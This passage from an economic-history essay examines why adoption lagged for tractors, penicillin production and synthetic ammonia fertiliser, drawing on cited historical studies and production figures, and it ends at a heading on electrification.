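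Stokey (2018) accepts their explanation of tractors and reports a similar result for 12 industrial innovations, whose speed of adoption depended on how profitable they were and how much they cost to install. But with only 12 cases and a separate constant for each industry, a close fit is fairly easy to achieve.

### What the tractor could not yet do

Daniel Gross (2017) argues in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that the usual accounts, including Manuelli and Seshadri's, leave out how much a tractor's usefulness varied from farm to farm. Early tractors sat low and had wheels at a fixed width, so they could plough a field but could not weed between rows of growing corn without crushing the plants. A 1922 study found that they could do 77 per cent of the field work for common grains but only 38 per cent for row crops. A corn farmer with a tractor still needed four to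 six horses for the remaining work, and five or six could run the whole farm without one, so a tractor would have replaced hardly any horses.

International Harvester solved this problem with the Farmall, which went on sale in 1925 with high clearance and adjustable wheels. Competitors soon copied it. If usefulness determined adoption, tractors should have spread first in wheat country and then, once the new design was common, in corn country. Daniel Gross found this pattern in county records. From 1925 to 1930, tractor use rose by 0.4 percentage points more for each extra percentage point of farmland under wheat, but the share under corn made no difference. From 1930 to 1940, the pattern reversed.

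This evidence also weakens Clarke's explanation that Corn Belt farmers lacked credit until New Deal programmes supported crop prices and lending in the 1930s. Farmers in North and South Dakota were among the first to buy tractors in the 1920s, although wheat prices had collapsed and foreclosure rates were close to 50 per cent. Lack of credit may still have stopped some corn farmers, but many of those Clarke counted as too slow had good reason to keep their horses.

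Farmers were rational to wait, but the wait could have been shorter. Manuelli and Seshadri take the improvement of tractors as given and do not ask why it took so long. Manufacturers knew there was a large market for a general-purpose tractor, but Ford, the market leader, had no programme to develop one. In 1921, International Harvester's executives voted to stop funding their programme, and it survived only because the company's president had set aside special funds. Daniel Gross suggests that companies invested too little in developing general-purpose tractors because part of the benefit would go to the makers of ploughs, harvesters and other implements. He estimates that if tractors had spread as fast in corn country as in wheat country, the Midwest would have had about 26 per cent more of them in 1930, saving labour equal to about a tenth of the region's farm employment.

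## From laboratory result to mass production: penicillin

From 1941 on, penicillin was delayed by scale-up, the step from laboratory to factory, which also held back synthetic ammonia. Unlike Corn Belt farmers in the 1920s, who often lost nothing by waiting to buy a tractor, doctors had every reason to want penicillin. It could cure infections that surgery and other drugs had failed to cure, but in 1941 nobody could make enough of it to finish treating one patient.

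Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, discovered penicillin in 1928. Eleven years passed before a team set out to turn it into a drug, about two more before doctors gave it to a sick patient, and another three before factories could supply an army. The length of the lag depends on what counts as the working invention. Plentiful supply came about sixteen years after Fleming showed that a mould killed bacteria on a plate, but about four years after the first proof, in May 1940, that penicillin cured an infected animal.

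### The decade after Fleming's discovery

The mould had drifted on to a plate of staphylococci, and the bacteria near it had died. Fleming grew it in broth and found that the broth killed several dangerous kinds of bacteria and did not harm laboratory animals. According to the Agricultural Research Service's *The Rescue of Penicillin*, the broth still worked when he diluted it 800-fold. He published his results in 1929 and sent samples of the mould to anyone who asked, so secrecy did not cause the delay.

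Costello (1966), in *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry*, attributes the delay to production problems. The mould made very little penicillin, Fleming could not separate it from the broth, and the broth lost its strength so unpredictably that he could hardly compare one test with another. He also had no chemistry laboratory on hand (Gerberi, 2024, *Alexander Fleming*). Fleming wrote in 1940 that he had tried penicillin as an antiseptic on a few patients with fairly good results, but that "the trouble of making it seemed not worthwhile".

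Few people expected such a drug to exist. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) explains that a syphilis treatment introduced in 1910 had raised hopes of finding chemicals that would kill other bacteria inside the body, but two decades of searching had produced none. Interest revived only in the mid-1930s, when German and French researchers discovered the sulfa drugs. Drug manufacturers were not hopeful either. Charles Thom, the US Department of Agriculture's expert on moulds, found that several large bacteriological laboratories had asked for Fleming's mould between 1933 and 1940, but no drug manufacturer had.

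Technical problems explain only part of the decade's delay. A team at Oxford University solved the extraction problem within about a year of starting work in 1939, which suggests that a similar group of chemists could have solved it some years earlier if anyone had thought it worth trying.

### Purification and the first patients

Ernst Chain, a biochemist at Oxford, found Fleming's paper while reading about natural substances that kill bacteria. A culture of the mould was already in his building, because a former head of the department had obtained it for a different study. Howard Florey, the new head, formed a team in which Norman Heatley grew the mould and Chain purified the penicillin.

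Extraction was difficult because penicillin passes from water into an organic solvent only when the water is acidic, but acid also destroys it. The team chilled the broth, acidified it briefly, moved the penicillin into a solvent and drew it back into non-acidic water. These two transfers left most of the impurities behind. Drying this solution gave a brown powder that kept its strength.

The researchers then injected eight mice with a lethal dose of streptococci and gave penicillin to four of them. By the next morning the four untreated mice had died and the four treated mice were alive. Gaynes dates this test to May 1939, but Costello and Gerberi put it in 1940, which fits better with the team's publication of the result that August.

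In February 1941, an Oxford policeman with abscesses all over his body became the first patient to receive penicillin for an infection. He improved strikingly within a day, but the supply ran out and he died a few weeks later. The team then treated mainly children, who needed smaller doses.

Costello estimates that the Oxford team's work to turn Fleming's discovery into a workable drug cost about $75,000. By mid-1944, American manufacturers had spent $20 million on penicillin plants, according to Time's *Penicillin Production*. By these figures, developing the drug cost less than 0.5 per cent of what was spent on factories to produce it.

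The Oxford laboratory had become a small factory, with hundreds of culture vessels, according to the National Library of Medicine. British companies such as Glaxo took an interest, but the war had absorbed most of the chemical industry's capacity. Florey concluded that large-scale production in Britain was probably impossible, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. He and Heatley took the mould to the United States in the summer of 1941.

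### Raising the yield at Peoria

Officials sent them to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, which was already growing moulds to find uses for corn steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch. Andrew Moyer, the laboratory's specialist in mould nutrition, added the liquor to the penicillin broth. By 26 November 1941, he and Heatley had raised the yield tenfold. Adding milk sugar then doubled the yield.

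The laboratory also looked for a better mould. Thom had about 1,000 strains of *Penicillium* in his collection, and only one besides Fleming's made any penicillin. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* (Landecker, 2015) describes how the US Army flew in soil from around the world, but the best strain came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a Peoria market. Gaynes puts its yield at six times that of Fleming's mould. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin and elsewhere then developed still better strains from it, partly by causing mutations with X-rays and ultraviolet light.

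| Change | Reported gain in yield |
|---|---|
| Corn steep liquor in the broth | 10 times |
| Milk sugar added | 2 times |
| Cantaloupe strain instead of Fleming's | 6 times |

If these gains multiply, they come to a 120-fold increase, not counting the gains from the mutants. Robert Coghill, who led the Peoria work, gave a similar figure in 1944, when he said his laboratory's methods had sped up production 150-fold.

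Factories did not get the full benefit immediately. When Pfizer began growing the mould in 1941, it recovered about one part of penicillin per million parts of broth. By mid-1944, typical factory broth contained 20 to 60 parts per million. Costello writes that half a litre of broth yielded a million units by 1945, which would be about 1,200 parts per million. An improvement of at least twentyfold in roughly a year seems too large, so his figure may come from the best strains or from a later date.

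Penicillin remained scarce even after laboratory yields improved. Four American companies had agreed to attempt large-scale production, but by March 1942, four months after Moyer's tenfold gain, they had made only enough to treat one patient. *Certification of Antibiotics*, a 1956 account by Welch, the US Food and Drug Administration official in charge of testing the drug, says that the supply for all of 1942 would probably not have treated a hundred patients.

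### From flasks to tanks

The mould needs air, so at first producers grew it as a mat on the surface of shallow broth. Output therefore depended on surface area, and deeper vessels did not help. Workers had to fill, seed, check and empty every flask or pan by hand, and at Oxford each batch took about ten days.

The alternative was to grow the mould throughout a deep tank by pumping air into the broth and stirring it. A 10,000-gallon tank holds as much broth as 38,000 one-litre flasks, and a few skilled operators can run it. Coghill suggested this method at his first meeting with Florey, in July 1941. Manufacturers already grew other moulds in large vats to make acids for the food industry, and Pfizer had used a mould to make citric acid since 1919. The main idea was therefore available almost three years before tanks produced penicillin in large quantities.

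Engineers spent most of those years making the idea work for a fragile mould. Stray bacteria grew well in the sugary broth and could destroy all the penicillin in three hours. In a tank, that could mean losing thousands of gallons rather than a single flask. Engineers had to sterilise the tank, the broth and the pipes, and remove every microbe from the air they blew through the broth for days. They had to stir hard enough to spread the oxygen without breaking the mould's fine threads, which stopped making penicillin if they broke. They also had to keep the broth at 24°C while the growing mould gave off heat. Extracting the penicillin was also risky, and BusinessWeek's *Push for Penicillin* (1943) reported that companies sometimes lost batches during refining.

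Once the tanks worked, they cut the minimum growing time from six days to three. Costello credits the method to Peoria, Gaynes to researchers at the drug companies, and Time's later article to Pfizer. They may be describing different steps, since a method that works in a laboratory vat still needs a lot of development before it can be used in a tank the size of a room. As a result of the new method, Lederle, which had entered the industry with surface culture, had given up making penicillin by 1947.

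### Output and price

American production rose more than 300-fold in two years. The table's output figures come from HistoryNet, in units, and from Welch, by weight. The prices, from several sources, are for 100,000 units, about a tenth of what doctors used to treat a severe case of blood poisoning in 1944.

| Year | Billion units | Pounds | Price per 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 29 | up to $20 |
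| 1944 | 1,633 | 3,200 | about $3.50 in mid-year |
| 1945 | 7,052 | 14,000 | – |
| 1946 | – | – | about $0.55 in mid-year |
| 1947 | – | – | $0.30 |
| 1951 | – | 636,000 | – |
| 1953 | – | 756,000 | – |
| 1955 | – | – | less than $0.02 |

The 1946 price is from the Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin*, which gives it per "dose" without specifying the size. The dose was probably 100,000 units, because the 1943 price in *Penicillin* is $20, the same as the Army's price for that quantity.

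Published totals for 1945 disagree. MIT Technology Review gives more than 6.8 trillion units, HistoryNet gives 7.052 trillion, and some other accounts give 7.952 trillion. One of the last two figures may be a misprint of the other. The nearest thing to an official check is Welch's weight of 14,000 pounds, which would be about 7.6 trillion units at the potency he gives for 1945, around 1,200 units per milligram. That falls between the last two totals and cannot settle which is right, but the uncertainty is small compared with the increase since 1943.

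Sources also disagree about when the supply of penicillin became adequate. Gaynes writes that there was enough for the Allied forces by September 1943. That same month, the Army's Surgeon General said that the industry could make only enough to treat a few hundred cases a week. Welch, whose agency was responsible for testing the drug, says only that supply met the forces' "early demands". American plants made 100 billion units in May 1944, 250 times as many as in May 1943. This was enough for the wounded of the Normandy landings in June. Civilian demand still far exceeded supply, because doctors kept finding new uses for the drug. Ordinary patients could not get it freely until 1945.

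Penicillin's effect on national death rates is harder to date, because sulfa drugs had been reducing deaths from some of the same infections since the late 1930s. Not all of the fall in mortality can therefore be due to penicillin. Its effect on individual patients was easier to see. Any doctor could tell that it helped people with staphylococcal infections of the blood, about 80 per cent of whom had died before it arrived.

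### What the war changed

The American government began organising production before the country entered the war. In October 1941, its new Committee on Medical Research met Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle to propose a joint programme. In December, ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the companies agreed to put research staff on penicillin and report their results to the committee, which would pass them on. They also received copies of the Department of Agriculture's patent application for the deep-tank process. The department later licensed its patents free to any qualified firm.

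The Army started by ordering 150 million units of penicillin a week in the spring of 1943, enough for about 150 severe cases, and took 85 per cent of American output in 1944. It paid as much as $20, so companies could sell everything they made while their methods were still expensive. Taxpayers also carried part of the risk of building plants, because the government let manufacturers write off the cost against tax much faster than usual.

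In 1943 the War Production Board rationed industrial materials, so firms needed more than money to get steel tanks, pumps and compressors. The Board gave penicillin plants a top priority rating, but it could also withhold materials from a firm that would not cooperate. Costello suggests that this left manufacturers little choice about accepting the government's research contracts.

Clinical testing continued while production expanded. In 1943, doctors ran trials on wounded soldiers in Utah and New York, and the drug's effects were so quick and large that they did not need many patients to see them. That September, six Food and Drug Administration technicians with home-made equipment began testing every lot for strength, sterility and toxicity. Congress did not make such testing compulsory until July 1945, when the industry was already supplying the public.

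Gerberi credits much of the speed to an unprecedented free exchange of technical information, but Costello's archival evidence shows that the exchange had limits. In August 1943, the committee's chairman, A. N. Richards, complained that Merck and Squibb were sharing findings with each other and Pfizer was sharing some of its findings with Merck, but there was otherwise no pooling. He was referring to research on making penicillin chemically, which companies hoped would lead to valuable patents. They seem to have shared more readily where they had less to gain from secrecy.

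### The attempt at chemical synthesis

Many chemists expected fermentation to be a stopgap. Merck had seen chemical synthesis make the extraction of vitamin B from natural sources obsolete, and it feared that synthesis would do the same to any investment in growing mould. British and American chemists therefore spent much of the war trying to make penicillin from simpler chemicals. Of the 56 American research contracts for which Costello had data, nine were with drug companies, all of them for synthesis. The companies strengthened their claim to any patents by turning down government money for this work.

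None of them found a usable method. For most of the war, they did not know the structure of the molecule they were trying to build. Dorothy Hodgkin, a chemist at Oxford, determined the structure in 1945 from the way penicillin crystals scatter X-rays. The molecule has a strained ring of four atoms at its centre, which breaks apart under many of the conditions chemists normally use to join molecules. John Sheehan, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, succeeded in 1957 after nine years of work, but by then fermentation was so cheap that no synthetic route could compete.

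Costello argues that the effort to synthesise penicillin delayed its production. In his view, firms put their scientists on synthesis, the less promising method, because they could not hope for strong patents on the natural product, and production took off only after the government settled the patent question early in 1944. The motive is well documented, but the delay is less certain. He does not show that fermentation work lacked qualified people, and synthetic chemists might not have been much help in designing tanks. Merck and Pfizer both joined the synthesis programme, yet they were also the two largest producers of natural penicillin in early 1944. Government scientists favoured synthesis too, at a time when yields from the mould were tiny. The synthesis effort looks like a reasonable bet that failed, although companies' hopes for patents probably made it larger than it should have been.

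### Whether peacetime would have been slower

The Good Science Project, which campaigns for changes in how governments fund research, argues that without such coordination penicillin might have arrived much too late. This is almost certainly true for the soldiers of 1944, but the evidence is mixed on how much longer everyone else would have waited.

Manufacturers had ignored the mould throughout the 1930s, and even in 1941 they hesitated to build plants for a process they expected to become obsolete. In peacetime, no buyer would have paid a company $20 per 100,000 units for everything it could make. It is also hard to imagine 21 manufacturers building plants at once for a drug whose production method was still changing every few months.

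However, some of the most important steps did not depend on mobilisation. Merck says it began studying penicillin in 1939, and Pfizer began funding research at Columbia University in 1940, after reading the Oxford results. Moyer achieved his tenfold gain before the United States entered the war. The war also caused part of the delay by occupying the British companies that would have been Oxford's natural partners.

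The Netherlands offers a rough test of how far a company could get with little outside help. In 1943, under German occupation, a yeast and spirits manufacturer in Delft secretly began looking for penicillin with only Fleming's 1929 paper as a guide. Its scientists tested 18 moulds from a Dutch collection, found one that worked and grew it in milk bottles. A Swiss journal article smuggled to them in the summer of 1944 described the Allied methods, including the use of corn steep liquor. They were producing a drug by July 1944 and selling it by January 1946. Starting from an old paper, a firm that understood fermentation had a commercial product in about three years. French researchers, by contrast, made only enough to treat about 30 patients before the war ended.

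This suggests that peace would have delayed plentiful penicillin by some years, though probably not by decades. Mobilisation did more to increase output in 1944 and 1945 than to speed the discovery of how to produce the drug. Modern drug development is a poor guide to how long penicillin would have taken in peacetime. Boyd, Teng and Frei (2021), in *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*, put the usual time from preclinical work to market at at least 10 to 12 years, but much of that goes on trials and approvals that no regulator required in the 1940s.

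The next antibiotic, streptomycin, shows how much of penicillin's delay came from having to learn to make such drugs. Researchers at Rutgers University discovered streptomycin, which works against tuberculosis, in 1943, and Merck had it on the market in 1946. Manufacturers made 3,800 pounds that year, more than all the penicillin they made in 1944. Welch attributes this directly to what manufacturers had learned from penicillin.

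### Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines of 2020 benefited from earlier work in a similar way. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence around 10 January, and by 13 January the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design. The first volunteer received it on 16 March. American regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Design took days, and testing and manufacture took almost all of the remaining eleven months.

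Researchers could design the vaccine quickly because its parts had already been studied for years. They had learned how to alter messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions into cells, so that the body would tolerate it, and how to protect it in tiny particles of fat. Work on an earlier coronavirus had shown how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. Researchers had done no comparable preparatory work for penicillin by 1928.

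Governments again ordered large quantities of COVID-19 vaccines and paid for production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. But they could not shorten testing as much as the wartime authorities had. Doctors could see within a day that a dying patient was recovering on penicillin, whereas researchers testing a vaccine have to give it or a placebo to tens of thousands of healthy people and wait until enough of them fall ill. Manufacturing also took time, and most countries were still short of doses well into 2021.

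## Waiting for companion inputs and demand: synthetic ammonia

Synthetic ammonia went from the laboratory to a factory in four years, without the government orders that paid for many of the penicillin plants. Most of it now becomes nitrogen fertiliser, but world use of nitrogen fertiliser rose steeply only after about 1950, some forty years after the invention. Engineering explains little of this delay, because manufacturers knew how to make the fertiliser for most of that time. Many farmers had no good reason, or no means, to buy more of it.

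Crops need nitrogen to make protein. Air is 78 per cent nitrogen, but in a form that most plants cannot use. Farmers traditionally replaced the nitrogen their harvests removed by spreading manure and growing legumes such as clover, whose root bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form crops can use. By the late nineteenth century they could also buy Chilean nitrate and ammonium sulphate, a by-product of making coke from coal. *Long-Range Perspectives on Inorganic Fertilizers in Global Agriculture* (Smil, 1999) estimates that these two products supplied less than 0.4 million tonnes of nitrogen in 1900, when the world's crops took up about 11 million. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would need a synthetic source of nitrogen to feed itself.

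### From Haber's apparatus to the Oppau plant

Ammonia forms from nitrogen and hydrogen in a reversible reaction:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction gives off heat and turns four volumes of gas into two. At low temperatures the balance favours ammonia, but the gases react too slowly to be useful. Heating them speeds up the reaction but also breaks the ammonia apart. In 1905 Fritz Haber, a chemist at Karlsruhe, reported that at about 1,020°C only 0.012 per cent of the gas was ammonia. High pressure increases the yield because ammonia takes up less room than the gases that form it. A catalyst, which speeds up a reaction without being consumed, allows a lower temperature.

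Chemists had been trying to make ammonia this way for about a century. In 1900, Wilhelm Ostwald thought he had succeeded with an iron catalyst, but Carl Bosch, a young chemist at the German company BASF, found that the nitrogen in Ostwald's ammonia had come from the iron (Johnson, 2022, *Making Ammonia*). Haber at first avoided high pressure because it was technically difficult, but changed his mind after Walther Nernst, a more senior chemist, publicly criticised his measurements.

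On 2 July 1909, Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol showed BASF an apparatus that made ammonia continuously. At about 175 atmospheres and 550°C, an osmium catalyst could produce gas containing 8 per cent ammonia. The apparatus removed the ammonia and recirculated the remaining gas, so a low yield on each pass did not matter much. Iron also worked, producing about 250 grams of ammonia an hour per litre of catalyst space according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, but osmium and uranium produced considerably more.

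BASF put Bosch in charge of scaling this up to a factory. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, Bosch (1932) lists three problems his staff worked on at the same time: getting cheap gases, finding a practical catalyst and building a reactor that would last. They made the hydrogen from coke and steam, and it remained the largest cost in the process.

Osmium was a good catalyst, but the world had only a few kilograms of it by Bosch's account, or a few dozen by Johnson's. Alwin Mittasch led the search for a replacement. According to the biographical entry *Mittasch, Alwin*, he supposed that the metal briefly combined with nitrogen during the reaction, and he knew that certain oxides helped such compounds form. His team therefore tested mixtures as well as pure metals, in 24 small reactors that ran day and night. BASF applied for a patent on mixed catalysts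 in January 1910, only six months after Haber's demonstration. Porous iron with small amounts of aluminium and potassium oxides gave the best combination of performance and cost.

The search eventually ran to 20,000 tests, according to Bosch, though Johnson says it was 20,000 materials. At the 50 to 100 materials a week that Johnson reports, testing 20,000 would have taken at least four years. Most of the work must therefore have gone into improving a type of catalyst that BASF already had.

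The reactor was harder. Bosch's first two production tubes burst after 80 hours. Bosch, who had trained as a metallurgist, examined the steel under a microscope and found that hot hydrogen had entered it and removed the carbon that gave it strength. Every otherwise suitable material he tried either failed in the same way or let the hydrogen through. He therefore used two layers. A thin liner of soft steel kept the gas in, and a thick outer jacket, pierced with small holes, withstood the pressure. Hydrogen that seeped through the liner escaped through the holes before it could damage the jacket.

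BASF had a reactor of this kind by March 1911, but external heating cracked the jackets and caused a series of explosions. Its engineers still had to solve this problem, and they also spent years improving compressors that had run for no more than half a day at a time.

The Oppau plant, near BASF's headquarters, started up on 9 September 1913, according to BASF's *Who we are*. BASF had taken 17 years to develop synthetic indigo, so four years for ammonia was fast for the company. The company could put a large staff on every part of the problem at once, and it knew that farmers already bought nitrogen from Chile. Oppau fixed about 7,300 tons of nitrogen in its first year, according to Slate (2013), or roughly 2 per cent of what Chile and the coke works supplied worldwide in 1900.

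### War, secrecy and the Depression

Less than a year later, the First World War cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, which it needed for explosives as well as fertiliser. Factories turned ammonia into nitric acid for explosives, so much of the new output never reached farms. But the war also gave Germany a reason to build far more capacity, including a giant plant at Leuna, and the country went from importing nitrogen to exporting it. Smil concludes that the war accelerated the development of ammonia synthesis. It probably delayed the use of synthetic ammonia as fertiliser for a few years, then made more of it available than there would otherwise have been.

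Other countries found the process difficult to copy because the patents described the chemistry but not how to keep a high-pressure plant running. The United States government built an ammonia plant at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, during the war and never got it to work properly. But by the early 1920s, Georges Claude in France and Luigi Casale and Giacomo Fauser in Italy had developed their own versions. Secrecy and lack of experience therefore delayed the most capable rivals by at most about a decade.

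The Depression then stopped the expansion. By the early 1930s, manufacturers could make far more nitrogen than farmers would buy, and the main producers formed a cartel to restrict output. Crop prices had collapsed, so an extra sack of grain no longer paid for much fertiliser. Idle plants are strong evidence that production technology did not limit fertiliser use in those years. After a brief recovery, the Second World War diverted ammonia to explosives again. The war also left the United States with new government-built ammonia plants that could supply farmers afterwards.

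### Growth after 1950

The table gives world nitrogen fertiliser in millions of tonnes of nitrogen. The figures from 1950 to 1973 are for production and the rest are for supply or use, but the difference between these measures is small compared with the growth.

| Year | Million tonnes of nitrogen |
|---|---|
| 1900 | less than 0.4 |
| 1950 | 4.2 |
| 1960 | 9.8 |
| 1970 | about 30 |
| 1973 | 37.9 |
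| Late 1980s | nearly 80 |
| Late 1990s | just over 85 |
| 2005 | about 100 |
| Mid-2020s | about 115 |

Nitrogen fertiliser grew by about 5 per cent a year in the first half of the twentieth century, 9 per cent a year in the 1950s and 12 per cent a year in the 1960s. *Greenhouse gas emissions from global production and use of nitrogen synthetic fertilisers* puts the 1960s rate higher, at 15 per cent, and finds that use per person rose from about 3 kg in 1960 to 15 kg in 2018.

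Smil's figures show how little inorganic fertiliser farmers used in 1950. Fewer than half of American maize fields received any inorganic nitrogen that year, and the average was less than 8 kg per hectare. By the late 1990s, almost every field received some and the average was 140 kg. Yields had risen from under 2.5 tonnes per hectare to 8 tonnes, though better seed and other changes also contributed. In China, inorganic fertiliser supplied less than 2 per cent of the nitrogen reaching crops in 1950, when even the most productive rice paddies received none, and about 75 per cent in the late 1990s. In both countries, wider use required more farms to adopt fertiliser and existing users to apply more.

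Smil attributes the rise to population growth and to richer diets with more meat, since animals eat several kilograms of feed for each kilogram of meat. The world's population grew from 2.5 billion in 1950 to 6 billion by the end of the century. The world of 1930 did not need 85 million tonnes of nitrogen to feed itself, so some of the apparent delay was a lack of need. But population growth was not a fully separate cause, because fertiliser helped keep the additional people alive.

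### Cereals that fell over

A farmer who gave traditional wheat or rice a lot of nitrogen could lose part of the crop. The plants grew taller and their heads heavier, until the stems buckled in wind or rain and the grain rotted or was hard to harvest. Farmers call this lodging. This limited how much fertiliser was worth buying, even at a low price.

Short-stemmed varieties raised that limit because they stay upright under heavy fertilisation and put more of their growth into grain and less into straw. Japanese breeders released a short wheat called Norin 10 in 1935, and its seed reached American breeders after the Second World War. Norman Borlaug, an American plant scientist working in Mexico, crossed its descendants with local wheats, and farmers received the first resulting varieties in 1962. India imported large quantities of the seed in 1966, and the International Rice Research Institute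 in the Philippines released its short rice, IR8, the same year.

Part of this delay was biological, because breeders must grow each generation before they can select the next. Borlaug sped up the work by raising two crops a year in different parts of Mexico. The slow spread of knowledge and seed also contributed to the delay, since wheat with the trait he needed had been growing in Japan for almost thirty years.

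In his 1970 Nobel speech, Borlaug compared the new cereals to a catalyst that had ignited the Green Revolution, and fertiliser to the fuel for this rapid rise of harvests in Asia and Latin America. *Breeding progress of nitrogen use efficiency of cereal crops* also credits the combination of new varieties and fertiliser, because the varieties could turn higher doses of nitrogen into higher yields.

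Short-stemmed cereals cannot have started the boom in nitrogen fertiliser, because world production more than doubled in the 1950s, before these varieties had spread. They are a much better explanation for the growth in Asia, where fertiliser use began to rise rapidly in the second half of the 1960s. Even there, the new wheat did best on irrigated land, and governments were also expanding credit and subsidising fertiliser.

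### Cheaper plants and China's purchase

Ammonia also became cheaper to make. Its cost depends heavily on energy, because manufacturers get hydrogen from coal or natural gas and then compress it. Early coke-based plants used roughly 100 gigajoules per tonne of ammonia, and the natural-gas plants of the 1950s used about half as much.

In the mid-1960s, the American engineering firm M. W. Kellogg introduced large single-train ammonia plants. Older works had several production lines side by side, with piston compressors that used a lot of power. The new plants had one large line and centrifugal compressors, driven by steam from the plant's own waste heat. These compressors needed a large flow of gas to work well, so a typical plant made at least 500 tonnes of ammonia a day, about twenty times Oppau's daily output in its first year. The new plants needed about 40 gigajoules of energy per tonne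 of ammonia. Erisman, Sutton, Galloway and colleagues (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, put the minimum at 32 megajoules per kilogram of nitrogen, or about 26 gigajoules per tonne of ammonia.

Single-train plants arrived too late to explain the growth of the 1950s, but they helped sustain it. They also made it harder for a poor country to start small, because each plant needed a lot of capital, a reliable gas supply, and enough railways, depots and customers to absorb its output.

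China especially needed synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. Its farmers already recycled human and animal waste intensively, and Smil (2002), in *Nitrogen and food production*, reports that early in the twentieth century they applied about 50 kg of organic nitrogen per hectare, enough to feed about 5.5 people. Even in the best climates, organic methods could supply at most 120 to 150 kg per hectare. In the 1960s China built many small coal-based fertiliser plants, but they could not meet its needs. After relations with the United States improved in the early 1970s, it ordered 13 complete large plants from American, Japanese and European companies. By the end of the century, Chinese farmers were applying nearly 200 kg of inorganic nitrogen per hectare and feeding more than 10 people per hectare.

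The technology China bought was less than a decade old, but without the American trade embargo and its own policy of self-reliance, China could have bought older, less efficient plants long before. Better ammonia chemistry would have done little to shorten this political delay.

### Early and late adopters

The two world wars and the worst years of the Depression, from 1929 to 1933, take up about 14 of the 37 years between the opening of Oppau and 1950. Counting all 14 years as delay overstates their effect in one way, because wartime spending also funded new plants, and understates it in another, because low crop prices and damaged economies outlasted those years.

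Germany is the best place to look for the effect of these events because it had most of the companion inputs. It had the original plants, experienced engineers, railways and farm credit, and its governments promoted fertiliser. Yet van der Ploeg, Schweigert and Bachmann (2001), in *Use and Misuse of Nitrogen in Agriculture*, find that fertiliser use there also grew especially after 1950. West German production rose from 0.44 million tonnes in 1950 to 1.13 million in 1960, and French production also more than doubled. Neither increase depended on short-stemmed wheat from Mexico. Recovery from depression and war, along with rising demand for meat, is a more likely explanation.

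American farmers had better access to credit and transport than most, and by 1950 the majority planted hybrid maize, but they still used very little nitrogen. Land was plentiful, and many of them relied on manure, legumes and nitrogen already in the soil. Buying more had probably not been worth the cost for many of them, as for Corn Belt farmers who kept their horses. Japan, where scarce land gave farmers more reason to want cereals that responded to fertiliser, had bred them decades earlier.

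Depression and war cannot explain why India still used little nitrogen fertiliser in 1960, fifteen years after the Second World War ended. It produced less than 0.1 million tonnes that year and about 0.7 million in 1970. Shortages of suitable crop varieties, irrigation, credit and foreign currency are more plausible causes, but they eased at about the same time, so we cannot tell from national totals how much each one mattered.

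Much of sub-Saharan Africa waited even longer, although short-stemmed cereals and cheap ammonia both existed by 1970. Erisman and colleagues attribute the uneven access to fertiliser to financial, geographical and political constraints. Farmers have to pay for fertiliser months before the harvest. Poor roads also raise its price at the farm and lower the price the farmer gets for grain.

Depression and war probably caused much of the delay in industrial countries, while policy and missing complements probably caused most of it in Asia and Africa. No one has measured these shares precisely, and the comparison above cannot separate the causes because the countries differed in several ways at once.

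### How many people synthetic nitrogen feeds

By most estimates, synthetic nitrogen now feeds between 40 and 50 per cent of the world's population. Smil calculated his figure by adding up the nitrogen that reached cropland in the mid-1990s. Synthetic fertiliser supplied 78 million of the roughly 170 million tonnes, and the rest came from legumes, manure, rain and other sources. Because these other sources are hard to measure, he gave the synthetic share as a range of 44 to 51 per cent. Crops, eaten directly or fed to animals, provided about 85 per cent of the nitrogen in human food. Multiplying the two shares gives synthetic fertiliser's contribution to the world's dietary protein, 37 to 43 per cent.

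He checked this by estimating how many people farming could support without synthetic fertiliser. In 1900, 850 million hectares fed 1.625 billion people. At the same yields, the 1.5 billion hectares farmed in the late 1990s would have fed about 2.9 billion, or 3.2 billion with fish and grazing animals. That would have been 53 per cent of the population on the meagre diets of 1900, or 40 per cent on average modern diets. By this method, the share of people who depend on synthetic nitrogen is therefore 47 per cent assuming 1900 diets and 60 per cent assuming modern ones.

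Erisman and colleagues estimated that a hectare of arable land fed 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. To allow for other improvements in farming, they assumed that productivity would have risen by 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000 without extra nitrogen. In a simplified version of their calculation, a hectare would then have fed 1.9 × 1.2 = 2.3 people, so 47 per cent of the 2008 population depended on synthetic nitrogen. Their own estimates are 44 per cent for 2000 and 48 per cent for 2008.

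The result depends heavily on the assumption that other improvements raised productivity by 20 per cent. If they had raised it by 50 per cent, the same calculation would give 34 per cent, and with no improvement it would give 56 per cent. More recent figures do little to narrow this range. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) relies on the estimates by Smil and by Erisman and colleagues, among others, so its 40 to 50 per cent is not an independent check. *Self-fertilizing crops* (2025) puts the share of the food supply at just under half.

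These figures reflect how people eat now, and do not show that half of humanity would starve without synthetic nitrogen. Smil thinks rich countries could cut their use by half or even two-thirds and still have adequate diets, because much of it goes into producing meat and exports. Poor countries could cut far less. He estimated that even if everyone shared food equally and ate frugally, ammonia synthesis would have to supply at least a third of the nitrogen in the world's harvest.

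Without the Haber–Bosch process, farmers would presumably have grown more legumes and recycled more waste, but Our World in Data doubts that these methods could have replaced the process. Legumes in late nineteenth-century western Europe typically yielded less than half as much as cereals. Manure mostly returns nitrogen that crops have already taken from the soil, and much of today's manure contains nitrogen that first entered farming as synthetic fertiliser.

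## Replacing old plant and redesigning the factory: electrification

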